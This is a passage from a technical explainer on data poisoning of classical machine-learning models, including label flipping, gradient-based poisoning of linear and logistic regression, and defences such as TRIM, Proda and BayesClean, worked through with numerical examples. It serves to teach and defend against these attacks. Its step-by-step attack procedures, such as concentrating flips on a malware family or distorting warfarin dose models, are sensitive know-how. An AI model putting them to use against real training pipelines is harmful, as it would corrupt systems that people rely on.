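where s_j is the score of class j and y is the label. Only one of the wrong classes affects this loss, the one with the highest score.

For models with a non-convex loss, such as neural networks, Lu and colleagues say that the best choice is unclear and suggest the class with the largest training loss. (Unlike a convex loss, a non-convex one may have many local minima above its lowest value.) The largest loss usually belongs to the class with the lowest score, so this rule and the one for margin-based models usually pick opposite labels. Suppose a model must choose between 7, 1 and 0, and gives a picture of a 7 the scores 4, 2.5 and −3. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0007. The rule for margin-based models picks "1", with a log loss of 1.7, and the other picks "0", with a log loss of 7.2.

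If the model's probabilities are correct, the formula above favours "1", because the attacker would have to relabel 39% of similar 7s to make "1" the most frequent label, compared with 50% for "0". But a false "0" has a larger loss, so it changes the model's parameters more. That may matter more when the model can't fit the frequency of labels around every input and its parameters are a compromise between examples. An attacker who wants one specific error, such as 7s read as 1s, has to use the label that produces it.

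*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) simulates an attacker that chooses which examples to mislabel separately from which false labels to give them. The model under attack has one support vector machine per class, which distinguishes that class from all others. The attacker finds the training examples with the most influence on each machine, selects some of them at random and draws their false labels from a distribution fixed in advance.

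### Why these limits are optimistic

The limits describe the best rule that a flexible model could learn from unlimited data with randomly flipped labels. Real training sets are finite, and chance can make a false label the majority in a small group of examples. With two classes, uniform flips at a rate of 40% leave the threshold at 0.5. But if a decision tree's leaf holds five training examples that all truly belong to the same class, there is a 32% chance that at least three are mislabeled and the leaf predicts the wrong class. With 101 examples, the chance is about 2%.

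Nearest-neighbour classifiers also rely on a majority, giving an input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. If k is 1, an input whose closest example has a false label receives that label. Cannings and colleagues proved that if k grows suitably with the training set, the error approaches the lowest possible one under uniform flips at any rate below one half. They also found cases in which flips slightly improve such a classifier.

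More data doesn't help if the model cannot represent the label frequencies that flipping produces. Cannings and colleagues showed this with linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and puts a straight boundary between them. In their simulation, 90% of the examples belonged to a common class centred at −1 on the first feature, and 10% to a rare class centred at 1. They flipped 30% of the labels in each class. As the training set grew, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine approached the lowest possible error of 7.0%, but linear discriminant analysis did not.

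The reason is that 79% of the examples labelled "rare" now belong to the common class, and the algorithm fits a single bell curve to the mixture. With unlimited data, its boundary moves from 1.10 to 2.02 on the first feature. The error rises only from 7.0% to 8.6%, but recall for the rare class falls from 46% to 16%. Logistic regression has a similar weakness. After uniform flips at 30%, the true frequency of positive labels always lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but the sigmoid of a weighted sum with any non-zero weight runs from 0 to 1 as the features grow.

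The attacker can also use the examples' features to choose which labels to flip. The threshold formula applies separately at each input, using the flip rates among similar examples, so concentrated flips do more damage. Suppose an easily recognised malware family makes up 4% of the malware in a training set. Flipping the labels of a random 2.1% of all malware moves the detector's threshold only to 0.511. If the attacker makes all of these flips within the family, 52.5% of its examples are labelled "benign", and the detector classifies the whole family as benign.

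Flips concentrated in one region can do harm even if they affect both classes equally. If a fraction r of the labels in a region are flipped, predicting the wrong class there adds only 1 − 2r times as many training errors as it would with clean labels. If r is 0.4 in one region and zero elsewhere, an error in that region counts only a fifth as much as an error elsewhere. A model that cannot fit all regions may then sacrifice this one to do better on the others. For this kind of flip, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that certain losses still lead to the right classifier, but the proof requires that some classifier make no errors on clean data, so that no region has to be sacrificed.

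In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) compared patterns of flipped labels for neural networks. Scattered flips did little harm, and flips near the decision boundary shifted it. Clusters of flips far from the boundary were worse and could make a network learn complicated false boundaries. To create these clusters, the attacker trains a network and records throughout training how badly each possible label fits each example. The attacker then selects the examples with the worst-fitting alternative labels and gives each example the label that fits it worst. This attack substantially weakened 11 methods designed for learning from data with false labels.

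### Random flips that defeat boosting

Random label flips can leave the best classifier unchanged and still prevent an algorithm from finding it. Long and Servedio (2009) proved this for boosting in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*. Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce a loss. The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, including the exponential loss of AdaBoost and the log loss used by LogitBoost and logistic regression. For each such loss and every uniform flip rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset that some weighted vote classifies perfectly, but the algorithm misclassifies half of its examples when trained on the flipped labels.

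The dataset has four examples, two of them identical, and the true label of each is positive. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The table shows a version for log loss and a flip rate of 10%, using Long and Servedio's names for the examples.

| Example | Features (x₁, x₂) | Score with weights (2.2, 0) | Score with weights (2.45, 9.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
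| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Any positive w₁ classifies all four examples correctly if w₂ is zero. Without flips, training could keep increasing w₁ until every score was high. With flips, 10% of the large-margin example's copies are labelled negative, and their loss grows with w₁. At w₁ = 50, the penalisers and the puller would score a comfortable 1, but each falsely labelled copy of the large-margin example would have a loss of 50. Training therefore keeps w₁ small.

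The algorithm can then reduce the loss further only by increasing w₂. Each unit of w₂ adds 0.10 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.02 from each penaliser's score, so the puller's gain outweighs the penalisers' decrease at first. The average loss reaches its minimum of 0.561 at the weights (2.45, 9.27), compared with 0.588 at (2.2, 0). Both penalisers now have negative scores, and the model misclassifies two of the four examples.

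A model with a bias term could defeat this construction by always predicting "positive". Adding the mirror image of each example, with both features negated and a negative true label, prevents this and leaves the best weights unchanged. The construction therefore also works against ordinary logistic regression.

Two common ways to prevent overfitting, stopping early and limiting the total size of the weights, do not help. Long and Servedio rotated the four examples so that the algorithm reaches the bad weights in its first step, and they built another dataset on which limiting the weights fails. They also ran three boosting algorithms on 100 larger datasets with 21 yes-or-no features and 10% of the labels flipped. A majority vote of the features matched every true label, but the algorithms had average training errors of 33% (AdaBoost), 30% (LogitBoost) and 27% (MadaBoost).

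Researchers have disagreed about the cause. One explanation is that a convex loss keeps growing as an error gets larger, so a few examples the model cannot fit can dominate training, whereas a non-convex loss can level off. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes the failure this way, noting that the falsely labelled large-margin examples and pullers carry relatively large weight while each penaliser carries little. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost, an algorithm with a non-convex loss.

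In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers, rather than to the loss or the algorithm. The four examples support their argument. After the flips, 90% of the labels at each point are still positive, but no choice of two weights can produce a probability of 0.9 at all three distinct points. Even with log loss, a decision tree can put each point in its own leaf, learn a probability of 0.9 in each leaf, and classify every example correctly. Long and Servedio had themselves pointed out that boosting algorithms that build branching programs, a tree-like structure, can tolerate any uniform flip rate below one half.

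## How can false data distort a linear regression?

One false example can change every prediction of a linear regression, because the model applies the same feature weights to every input. An attacker also has more choice than in classification, since a numerical label can be wrong by any amount. The damage from a false label depends on the example's features.

### Leverage

Suppose a training set consists of the points (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), where the first number is the feature x and the second is the label y. With one feature, the weight and bias that give the smallest total squared error are

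w = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² and b = ȳ − w·x̄,

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over the training set. Here w is 1 and b is 0, and the line passes through all five points. The table shows how the line changes if an attacker injects one more example, which amounts to a sixth of the enlarged training set.

| False example | Leverage | Fitted line | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 2 | Mean squared error on the five true points |
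|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | x | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | 0.17 | x − 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.11 |
| (2, −2) | 0.38 | 0.5x − 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (10, −10) | 0.91 | −0.79x − 0.36 | −1.14 | −1.93 | 6.51 |

The example (0, −2) lies at the average of x, so it adds nothing to either sum in the formula for w. It lowers the average label, so the whole line drops by 1/3. The example (2, −2) has the same label but lies at the edge of the data, so it halves the slope. A single example at (10, −10) reverses the sign of the slope.

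Leverage measures this effect of position. For a training example at x, it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where n, the average and the sum all include the false example. If the example's label changes by 1, the line at that position moves by h. The clean line predicts 10 at x = 10, and the false label is 20 lower. With a leverage of 0.91, the example pulls the line down by 18.2 at that position, to −8.2.

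High leverage also makes a false example harder to find. The false example at (10, −10) is 1.8 away from the poisoned line, while the true example at (2, 2) is 3.9 away. An owner who removed the example with the largest error would remove a true one.

People often use a predicted number to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a predicted score of at least 1. The clean model approves the applicants at x = 1 and x = 2. After the attacker injects (2, −2), their predictions are 0 and 0.5, so the lender refuses both. Recall falls from 1 to 0, although the mean squared error is only 0.75. If the attacker injects (10, −10) instead, the lender again refuses both, and the prediction at x = −2 rises to 1.21, so the lender approves the applicant with the lowest true score. If the attacker injects (0, −2) instead, the lender refuses the applicant at x = 1 but still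 approves the one at x = 2. A numerical error changes a decision only if it moves the prediction across the threshold, and applicants close to the threshold are the easiest to affect.

### What ridge and lasso penalties change

Model owners often add a penalty to the loss to keep the weights small, which reduces overfitting. Ridge regression adds λ·Σw² and lasso adds λ·Σ|w|, where the sum runs over the feature weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. These penalties protect against poisoning less than one might expect.

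In the five-point example, adding 10w² to the total squared error adds 10 to the denominator of the formula for w. This penalty is very strong for so few points, which makes its effect easy to see. Without an attack, the slope is now 0.5 instead of 1. It falls to 0.29 if the attacker injects (2, −2) and to −0.71 with (10, −10). The penalty does little against (10, −10) because that example raises Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² from 10 to 93, so adding another 10 changes the slope only slightly. Against (2, −2), the penalty raises the mean squared error on the true points from 0.75 to 1.20, because the penalty and the false example both flatten the line.

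False data can make lasso drop a feature entirely. Adding 10|w| to the total squared error moves the numerator of the formula 5 closer to zero, and w becomes exactly zero if the numerator was already within 5 of zero. The slope on the clean data is again 0.5. One false example at (2, −2) reduces it to 0.13, and a second copy reduces it to zero, so the model no longer uses a feature that determined every true label. Without the penalty, the slope with both copies would be 0.27.

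A penalty limits how large the weights can become. Suppose all labels lie between 0 and 1, and the owner adds λ·Σw² to the mean squared error. Training could always set the feature weights to zero and predict the average label, which gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The fitted model's total loss cannot be higher than that, so λ·Σw² is at most 0.25 whatever the attacker injects. If λ is 0.1, the squared weights add up to at most 2.5. If λ is 0.001, the limit is 250, which is too loose to help much.

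### The gradient attack of 2018

With hundreds of features, an attacker needs a search method to find the most harmful examples. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues extended the gradient attacks on classifiers to linear regression. Their white-box attacker can inject examples with any features and labels within the normal range of the data. They rescaled every feature and label to between 0 and 1, so the attacker can't inject a point like (10, −10), but points at the corners of the range can still have high leverage.

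The attacker copies randomly chosen training examples and replaces each label y with 1 − y, or with 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. As in the attacks on classifiers, the attacker then adjusts the false examples one at a time along the gradient of the model's error, keeping each within the permitted range and refitting the model after every adjustment. The search stops when a full round of adjustments no longer increases the error.

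Earlier gradient attacks adjusted only the features, because a class label cannot change gradually, but Jagielski and colleagues adjusted the labels too. In ordinary regression, the gradient for a false label is proportional to the poisoned model's prediction at that point minus the clean model's prediction. Each step therefore pushes the label further in the direction the line has already moved.

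They tested the attack on three public datasets:

- **Warfarin:** 5,700 patients, with the dose of a blood thinner as the label
- **Loans:** 887,383 loans from a lending platform, with the interest rate as the label
- **Houses:** 1,460 houses, with the sale price as the label

Each test used 1,400 records, a third of them for training. The attack added false records to the training set until they made up between 4% and 20% of it. This raised the mean squared error to as much as 155.7 times that of a model trained without them.

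The damage depended heavily on the details of the search. For lasso on the house data at a poisoning rate of 20%, the baseline attack, which Jagielski and colleagues adapted from a 2015 attack on classifiers, produced a mean squared error of 0.054. Starting from rounded labels raised this to 0.172. Adjusting the labels along with the features, and measuring the damage on separate validation data, raised it to 0.369. A model that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.25 on these labels, so the poisoned model was worse than one that ignored its inputs. The loan data was harder to poison: at the same rate, the baseline attack gave an error of 0.027 and the best version only 0.038. A straight line fitted the loan data poorly even before the attack, which Jagielski and colleagues suggest left less room for false examples to differ from the true ones.

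On the warfarin data, a poisoning rate of 20% changed lasso's predicted dose by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients, at least 139% for half of them and at least 359% for a tenth. Ridge regression did no better, with a change of at least 151% for half of the patients. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients. The typical patient would therefore have received either almost no warfarin or far too much, but a doctor might well notice errors of this size.

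The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the false examples on a different sample from the same source, the damage was usually similar. On the house data, it ranged from about half the original damage for ridge regression to 1.8 times as much for lasso.

They also devised a faster attack that needs only the averages and covariances of the features, plus the ability to query the model. The attacker draws random examples from a normal distribution with those statistics, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and gets the model's prediction for each example. Each example is then given the label at the end of the range farther from its prediction. On the house data, this took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the gradient attack. It was usually less harmful than the gradient attack, but it did 11% more damage against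 lasso on the loan data.

### How TRIM works

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which tries to fit the model only to true examples. The owner has to tell it how many of the training examples are false. If there are n true and p false examples, TRIM proceeds as follows:

1. Choose n of the n + p examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every example, which is the difference between its label and the model's prediction.
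3. Keep the n examples with the smallest squared residuals and discard the rest for this round.
4. Refit the model to the examples kept, and repeat from step 2 until the loss stops changing.

With the five true points and the false example (2, −2), TRIM has to keep five of the six points. If it first leaves out (−2, −2), the fitted line is 0.29x − 0.24. The false example then has the largest residual, 2.35, followed by (2, 2) with 1.65. TRIM therefore drops the false example, restores (−2, −2) and finds the correct line on the next fit.

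The random start can also lead to the wrong answer. If TRIM begins by leaving out (2, 2), the line is 0.2x − 0.8. The residuals are then 2.4 for (2, 2) and 1.6 for (2, −2), so TRIM leaves out (2, 2) again, keeps the false example and stops. This happens with one of the six possible starts. If the false example is (10, −10), five of the six starts fail, because the example pulls the line towards itself whenever the first fit includes it. An owner can reduce this risk by running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss, which is zero for the correct line.

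Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for the best possible choice of n examples. In ordinary regression with n true and p false examples, the n examples kept include at least n − p true ones. The total squared error on the kept examples cannot exceed that of the clean model on the n true examples, because keeping exactly those was also an option. The mean squared error on these n − p true examples is therefore at most n/(n − p) times the clean model's error. With 400 true and 100 false examples, so that 20% of the enlarged set is poisoned, the factor is 1.33.

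The guarantee has two gaps. TRIM may stop before finding the best choice, as it does in the small example. The guarantee also doesn't cover up to p of the true examples, and the error on those can be large. If they all belong to one unusual group of patients, the model may predict the wrong doses for that group.

In the experiments, TRIM brought the error to at most 1% above the clean model's, in about 0.02 seconds. Older methods did much worse. The gradient attack had raised the error of ridge regression on the house data to 60 times its clean value. RANSAC, which fits the model to random subsets and counts the outliers, reduced this to 4.7 times. Huber regression, which penalises large residuals in proportion to their size instead of their square, had more than three times the error of the undefended model. RONI, a spam-filtering method that rejects examples if they harm the model's performance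 on a small validation set, increased the error by 18%.

### Guessing the number of false examples

TRIM was told the exact number of false examples, which an owner would not normally know. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned the warfarin, loan and house data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. The error on separate test data was lowest when the assumed rate matched the true rate of 4%. Lower guesses left false examples in the training set, and higher guesses removed true ones that the model needed.

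In an attack called Flip, the attacker doesn't know which regression method the victim uses and has only a substitute for the victim's training data. From this substitute dataset, the attacker picks the examples whose labels are closest to either end of the permitted range, moves each label to the opposite end, and injects the altered examples into the training data with their features unchanged. In tests on 26 datasets, a poisoning rate of 4% roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models.

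Such rates are plausible for the warfarin data, because its 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. When Müller and colleagues added 2% of false records, the median of the models' average errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth.

Huber regression was almost unaffected, with its average error rising from 8.40 to 8.46. The difference between the attacks may explain why this seems to contradict the results from 2018. Flip keeps the features of real patients and makes the labels extreme, which tends to produce the large residuals whose influence Huber regression is designed to limit. The gradient attack can also move an example to a position of high leverage, where it pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is small. Huber regression may then fail to limit its influence.

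To avoid guessing the proportion of false examples, Müller and colleagues ran TRIM repeatedly with increasing assumed rates and compared the training losses. The loss drops steeply while TRIM is still removing false examples and then levels off. Their method, iTrim, picks the first assumed rate at which the loss changes by less than a fixed threshold. On the warfarin data, it brought the median error back to 8.51. Across the 26 datasets, it also did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%, though they had used the same datasets to choose the threshold. The method depends on the loss clearly leveling off, which requires the false examples to have much larger residuals than the true ones.

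### Nopt and Proda

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, proposed both a stronger attack and an alternative to TRIM. The attacker in their main setting knows the learning algorithm and has a substitute dataset from the same distribution as the victim's. The attack, Nopt, uses the same gradient search as the 2018 attack but measures damage differently. It maximises

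|L(all examples)/L(true examples) − N/n|,

where L is the total loss, N is the number of all examples and n is the number of true ones. The expression is zero if the false examples fit the line as well as the true ones do.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced a higher mean squared error than the 2018 attack in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four types of regression. For ridge regression, the error rose from 0.134 to 0.145 on the warfarin data and from 0.036 to 0.15 on a bicycle rental dataset.

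The comparison may make Nopt look more effective than it is, because its objective includes the error on the false examples themselves, and Wen and colleagues describe the result as an effect on the training set's error. In the five-point example, after the attacker injects (2, −2), the mean squared error is 0.75 on the true points but 1.67 on all six. The false example accounts for more than half of the total squared error, but its error doesn't harm anyone who uses the model.

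Their defence, Proda, replaces TRIM's single random start with many small ones. For each start, it draws a group of γ examples at random, fits a line to them, keeps the n examples closest to that line and refits. It then chooses the fit with the lowest error. If a share α of the training set is false, the probability that a group contains only true examples is about (1 − α)^γ. Proda draws enough groups that the chance that every group contains a false example is below 1 in 100,000.

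This solves the case in which TRIM usually fails. With five true points and a false one at (10, −10), a random pair contains only true points two times out of three, and any two true points give the correct line. After ten pairs, Proda has almost certainly found that line.

The number of draws Proda needs grows quickly with the number of features, because each group needs at least one more example than there are features. If a fifth of the training set is false, groups of 6 require 38 draws, and groups of 50 require about 807,000. Wen and colleagues calculated from the number of draws that groups of 50 would take 807 seconds. The full house data has 275 features after conversion to numbers, so Proda would need groups of at least 276 and more than 10²⁷ draws. The tests of the defence used only the first three to eight features of each dataset. Wen and colleagues stress that TRIM could in theory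 take exponentially long, but they put its average time at 0.02 seconds.

Proda also needs an assumed poisoning rate. On the warfarin data, when the true rate was 20%, the error after the defence was 0.104 with an assumed rate of 10% and 0.003 with the correct rate. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20%, since guessing too high did little harm in their tests. But they measured the error on the examples the defence had kept, and this can fall simply because the defence has discarded true examples that are hard to fit. The error of 0.003 is far below the 0.036 for the clean data, which suggests that this happened. Müller and colleagues measured errors on separate test data and found that guessing too high harmed the model.

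### Poisoning categories

Datasets such as the house prices contain categories as well as numbers. To use a category in a regression, owners usually create one column for each possible value, such as each neighbourhood, and put a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Earlier attacks treated these columns as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards, or left them unchanged. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) instead included the choice of category in the attacker's optimisation problem. This makes the problem mixed-integer, meaning that it combines continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices.

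In this attack, the attacker knows the training data and the ridge penalty. Each false example gets a fixed label of 0 or 1, whichever is further from the original label. The attack first adjusts the numerical features. For each false example, it then tries the categories with the largest weights, which raise the prediction most, and those with the smallest weights, which lower it most. It picks whichever moves the prediction further from the label, keeps the change if it increases the damage, and refits the model. Finally, it adjusts the numerical features again.

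Guedes-Ayala and colleagues compared their attack with a 2021 attack by Şuvak and colleagues, which adjusts only the numerical features. They used 300 training examples and poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. With all features included, the new attack increased the mean squared error by a further 4.9% to 8.8% on the house training data and 4.0% to 6.0% on unseen houses. On the warfarin training data, it increased the error by a further 0.9% to 4.2%. The new attack took less than twice as long as the 2021 attack.

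These gains are modest, and they depend on the penalty. For the main tests, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on clean data. When they lowered it to 0.1, the average gain rose to between 22% and 36% on the house training data and between 11% and 31% on unseen houses. A weaker penalty lets the attacker distort the model more, as the limit on the weights would suggest. To narrow the search, they used the clean data to derive their own limit, which also tightens as λ grows. In practice an owner would choose λ using the poisoned data, so an attacker might be able to influence the penalty too, a possibility they leave to future work.

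Nobody knows how much stronger the best attack would be. A commercial solver could find it only when there was a single false example and at most two features of each type.

### False examples that look ordinary

An attacker who only tries to maximise the error tends to produce extreme examples, which a defence may detect. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied an attacker who weighs damage against the risk of detection. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the owner uses, and maximises

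α · damage − (1 − α) · risk.

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses, and damage is the model's error on validation data. If α is 1, the attacker ignores detection. To calculate the risk, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues shift the clean regression line up and down by one standard deviation of its residuals. They measure the mean squared error of the false examples against each shifted line and multiply the two errors. The risk is therefore low for a false label that is about as far from the clean line as an ordinary true label. They also divide damage and risk by reference values, because otherwise the larger quantity would dominate and the false examples would change abruptly from extreme to ordinary as soon as α fell below 1.

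Each false example that looks ordinary does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that supplying this many is realistic when the training data comes from sensors. An organisation often buys identical devices from a few suppliers, and an attacker who can break into one can break into many with little extra effort.

They tested ridge regression on four datasets: loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The defences were TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for examples with unusual gradients. Without a defence, attacks with a lower α did less damage. But when α was 0.1, most of the defences increased the test error compared with having no defence. Even when α was 1, some defences reduced the error only at poisoning rates below about 15% of the enlarged training set, and increased it above that.

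In a small synthetic example from the same study, the false examples lie close to the true ones, and TRIM discards several true examples but none of the false ones. The resulting line is further from the clean line than the one fitted to all the data. Knowing the exact number of false examples doesn't prevent this, because TRIM still treats the examples with the largest residuals as false. iTrim has the same weakness, since removing false examples this close to the true ones would not produce a clear bend in the training loss.

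Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which rejects examples based on how uncertain the model's prediction is at each point, without assuming what fraction of the data is poisoned. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is hard to detect and there are many false examples.

### Damage without false labels

An attacker can distort some regressions with examples whose labels are all correct. A learned index, for example, uses a model to predict a record's position in a sorted table from its key, such as a customer number. The label of each key is its position, so the model approximates the cumulative distribution of the keys.

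Suppose a table contains the keys 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, in positions 1 to 5. The line 1 + 0.1x predicts every position exactly. An attacker adds three records with the keys 1, 2 and 3. Each new record moves every larger key down one position, so the original keys are now in positions 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The best line for all eight records is about 2.5 + 0.15x, and its mean squared error on the original keys is 0.75.

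The largest residual now belongs to the original key 0, which is in position 1 but is predicted to be in position 2.5. A defence that removes records with large residuals would discard that key first. Even removing the attacker's three records from the training data would not restore the old model, because they would still be in the table and no straight line passes through the new positions of the original keys.

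## How can false data distort logistic regression and other linear classifiers?

A single false label distorts logistic regression less than linear regression, because log loss limits the label's influence. The attacker can still choose which examples to mislabel and where to place new ones, and both choices greatly affect the amount of distortion.

### What one flipped label does

Let y be 1 for "spam" and 0 for "legitimate", and let x include an extra feature that is always 1, so that the bias becomes one of the weights. The log loss of a legitimate email is then ln(1 + eᶻ), and its derivative with respect to the score z is p, the predicted probability of spam. For a spam email the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the derivative is p − 1. Both cases equal p − y. Since z is the sum of the weights times the features, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

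(p − y)x.

Training looks for weights at which these gradients add up to zero over the whole training set.

Flipping a label from "spam" to "legitimate" changes the factor from p − 1 to p, which adds exactly x to the gradient. For example, the small filter's email with "prize" twice and no "meeting" has features (2, 0, 1) and a spam probability of 0.92. It contributes a gradient of (−0.15, 0, −0.08) when labelled "spam" and (1.85, 0, 0.92) when labelled "legitimate". The difference is (2, 0, 1), which equals the email's features.

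The filter's confidence does not affect this change, but it does affect the loss, which rises by z when the label flips. An attacker who ranked spam emails by the rise in loss would therefore pick the ones the filter classifies most confidently, which are not necessarily the ones that move the weights most.

### Estimating the effect on a prediction

The attacker can estimate how a flip will change the score of a test input without training the model again. After one spam label flips, the gradients at the old weights no longer add up to zero but to xⱼ, the features of the flipped example. For log loss, the matrix of second derivatives that gradient attacks also use is

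H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. To bring the gradient back to zero, the weights have to move by roughly −H⁻¹xⱼ. The score of a test input xₜ therefore changes by about

−xₜᵀH⁻¹xⱼ.

The sign is positive if the flip goes from "legitimate" to "spam", and the effects of several flips add up. A ridge penalty of strength λ adds 2λ to each diagonal entry of H, as in Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. The influence functions that Koh and Liang introduced to machine learning in 2017 are based on the same relationship.

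The estimate is simplest to check on a model with a bias and no features. Suppose the model has 100 training examples, 50 of them positive, so the bias is 0 and every p is 0.5. H is then 100 × 0.25 = 25. If an attacker flips 10 positives, the estimated change in the score is −10/25 = −0.40, and the exact new bias is ln(40/60) = −0.405. The estimate is less accurate for larger attacks because p(1 − p) shrinks as the probabilities move away from 0.5. For 40 flips, the estimated change is −1.6, but the exact change is ln(10/90) = −2.2.

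When a classifier uses features, the effect of a false label depends on the example's feature values. Suppose a spam filter uses one feature that runs from −2, typical of legitimate mail, to 2, typical of spam. The training set has 20 emails at each whole number from −2 to 2, of which 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18, respectively, are spam. Training gives a weight of 1.10 and a bias of 0, which reproduce the spam shares of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% exactly. The table shows how the score of an email at 2, originally 2.20, changes if the attacker relabels two spam emails as legitimate.

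| Position of the two relabelled emails | Estimated change in score | Exact change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.49 | −0.44 |
| 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| −2 | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Flipping the two labels at −2 makes the email at 2 look more like spam. Those two emails were the only spam at that end of the range, so relabelling them makes the feature separate the classes better and raises its weight to 1.31. An attacker who flips labels without regard to position may therefore undo some of the damage.

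### How log loss limits each false example

In the gradient of the logistic loss, (p − y)x, the factor p − y always lies between −1 and 1, so one example contributes a gradient no longer than x. The gradient of squared loss, 2(ŷ − y)x, has no such limit. It grows in proportion to the label's distance from the prediction, so a false label a thousand times further away produces a gradient a thousand times as large.

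The cap applies only to the label. An attacker who injects an example can also make its feature vector x long, unless the owner restricts the range of the features. But long features have a drawback for the attacker, because the pull weakens as the prediction p approaches the false label y.

### Steering the model to a chosen target

An attacker can choose the model they want and then design false examples that make training produce it. This works if, at that model's weights, the gradient of the loss on the false examples is equal and opposite to the gradient on the true ones.

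Suppose the attacker wants the one-feature filter to have a weight and bias of zero, so that every email gets a spam probability of 0.5. At those values, the gradients of the 100 true emails add up to −42 for the feature and 0 for the bias. If feature values must lie between −2 and 2, each false email adds at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the feature's total, so the attacker has to inject at least 42. Half of them would have a feature value of 2 and the label "legitimate", and the other half a value of −2 and the label "spam". An attacker who can flip labels needs only 21 flips to bring the weight to zero, because flipping the label of an email at −2 or 2 changes the total by 2.

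With 44 false emails, the weight falls to −0.02 and the filter's accuracy on the true emails drops from 76% to 24%. The predictions depend on the weight's sign, so even a small negative weight reverses them. Reversing the original weight to −1.10 would take at least 332 false emails. At that weight, the model's predictions already match most of the false labels, so each false email contributes at most 0.25 to the gradient.

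The permitted range of the features matters even more. If the attacker can give an email a feature value of 84, a single such email labelled "legitimate" supplies 0.5 × 84 = 42. The weight drops to almost exactly zero and the bias to −0.02, so the filter lets every ordinary email through.

Researchers have turned this idea into general attacks. Mei and Zhu showed in 2015 how to find the smallest change to a training set that leads to a chosen model, and tested their method for logistic regression on spam emails. In 2021, Suya and colleagues devised an attack that adds false examples step by step. Costa and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, the trained model provably approaches any attainable target as the number of false examples grows. Suya and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the number of examples needed to reach a given target.

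Such a guarantee does not determine which target an attacker should choose. One approach is to flip many more labels than the real attack could, train a model on the altered data and use that model as the target. Lu and colleagues point out that this target may not be the most harmful one the attacker can reach.

### Searching for the worst attack

Costa and colleagues look for the most harmful attack directly, to learn how much more damage it could do than the attack a gradient search finds. In their version of the two-level problem, the attacker injects a fixed number of examples with fixed labels and chooses only their features, each between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to maximise the model's log loss on the clean training data, and the owner trains the model with a ridge penalty.

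With the ridge penalty, every poisoned training set leads to exactly one model, the one at which the total gradient is zero. This zero-gradient condition can replace the inner training problem, but it is hard for a solver to handle because it contains the sigmoid of every score. Costa and colleagues remove the sigmoids in three steps.

1. They write each example's loss as ln(1 + e^s), where s is the score for a legitimate email and minus the score for spam. For any number α between 0 and 1, the quantity ln(1 + e^s) + α ln α + (1 − α) ln(1 − α) − αs is never negative, and it is zero only if α is the sigmoid of s. For example, it is 0 if s is 0 and α is 0.5, but 0.43 if s is 2 and α is 0.5.
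2. They let the solver choose the α values freely and require the sum of these quantities over all examples to be at most zero. Since none can be negative, all must be zero, and every α equals the correct sigmoid. Using the condition on the gradient, they rewrite this requirement as a single convex inequality.
3. They replace the features of each false example with their product with α. The condition on the gradient is then linear.

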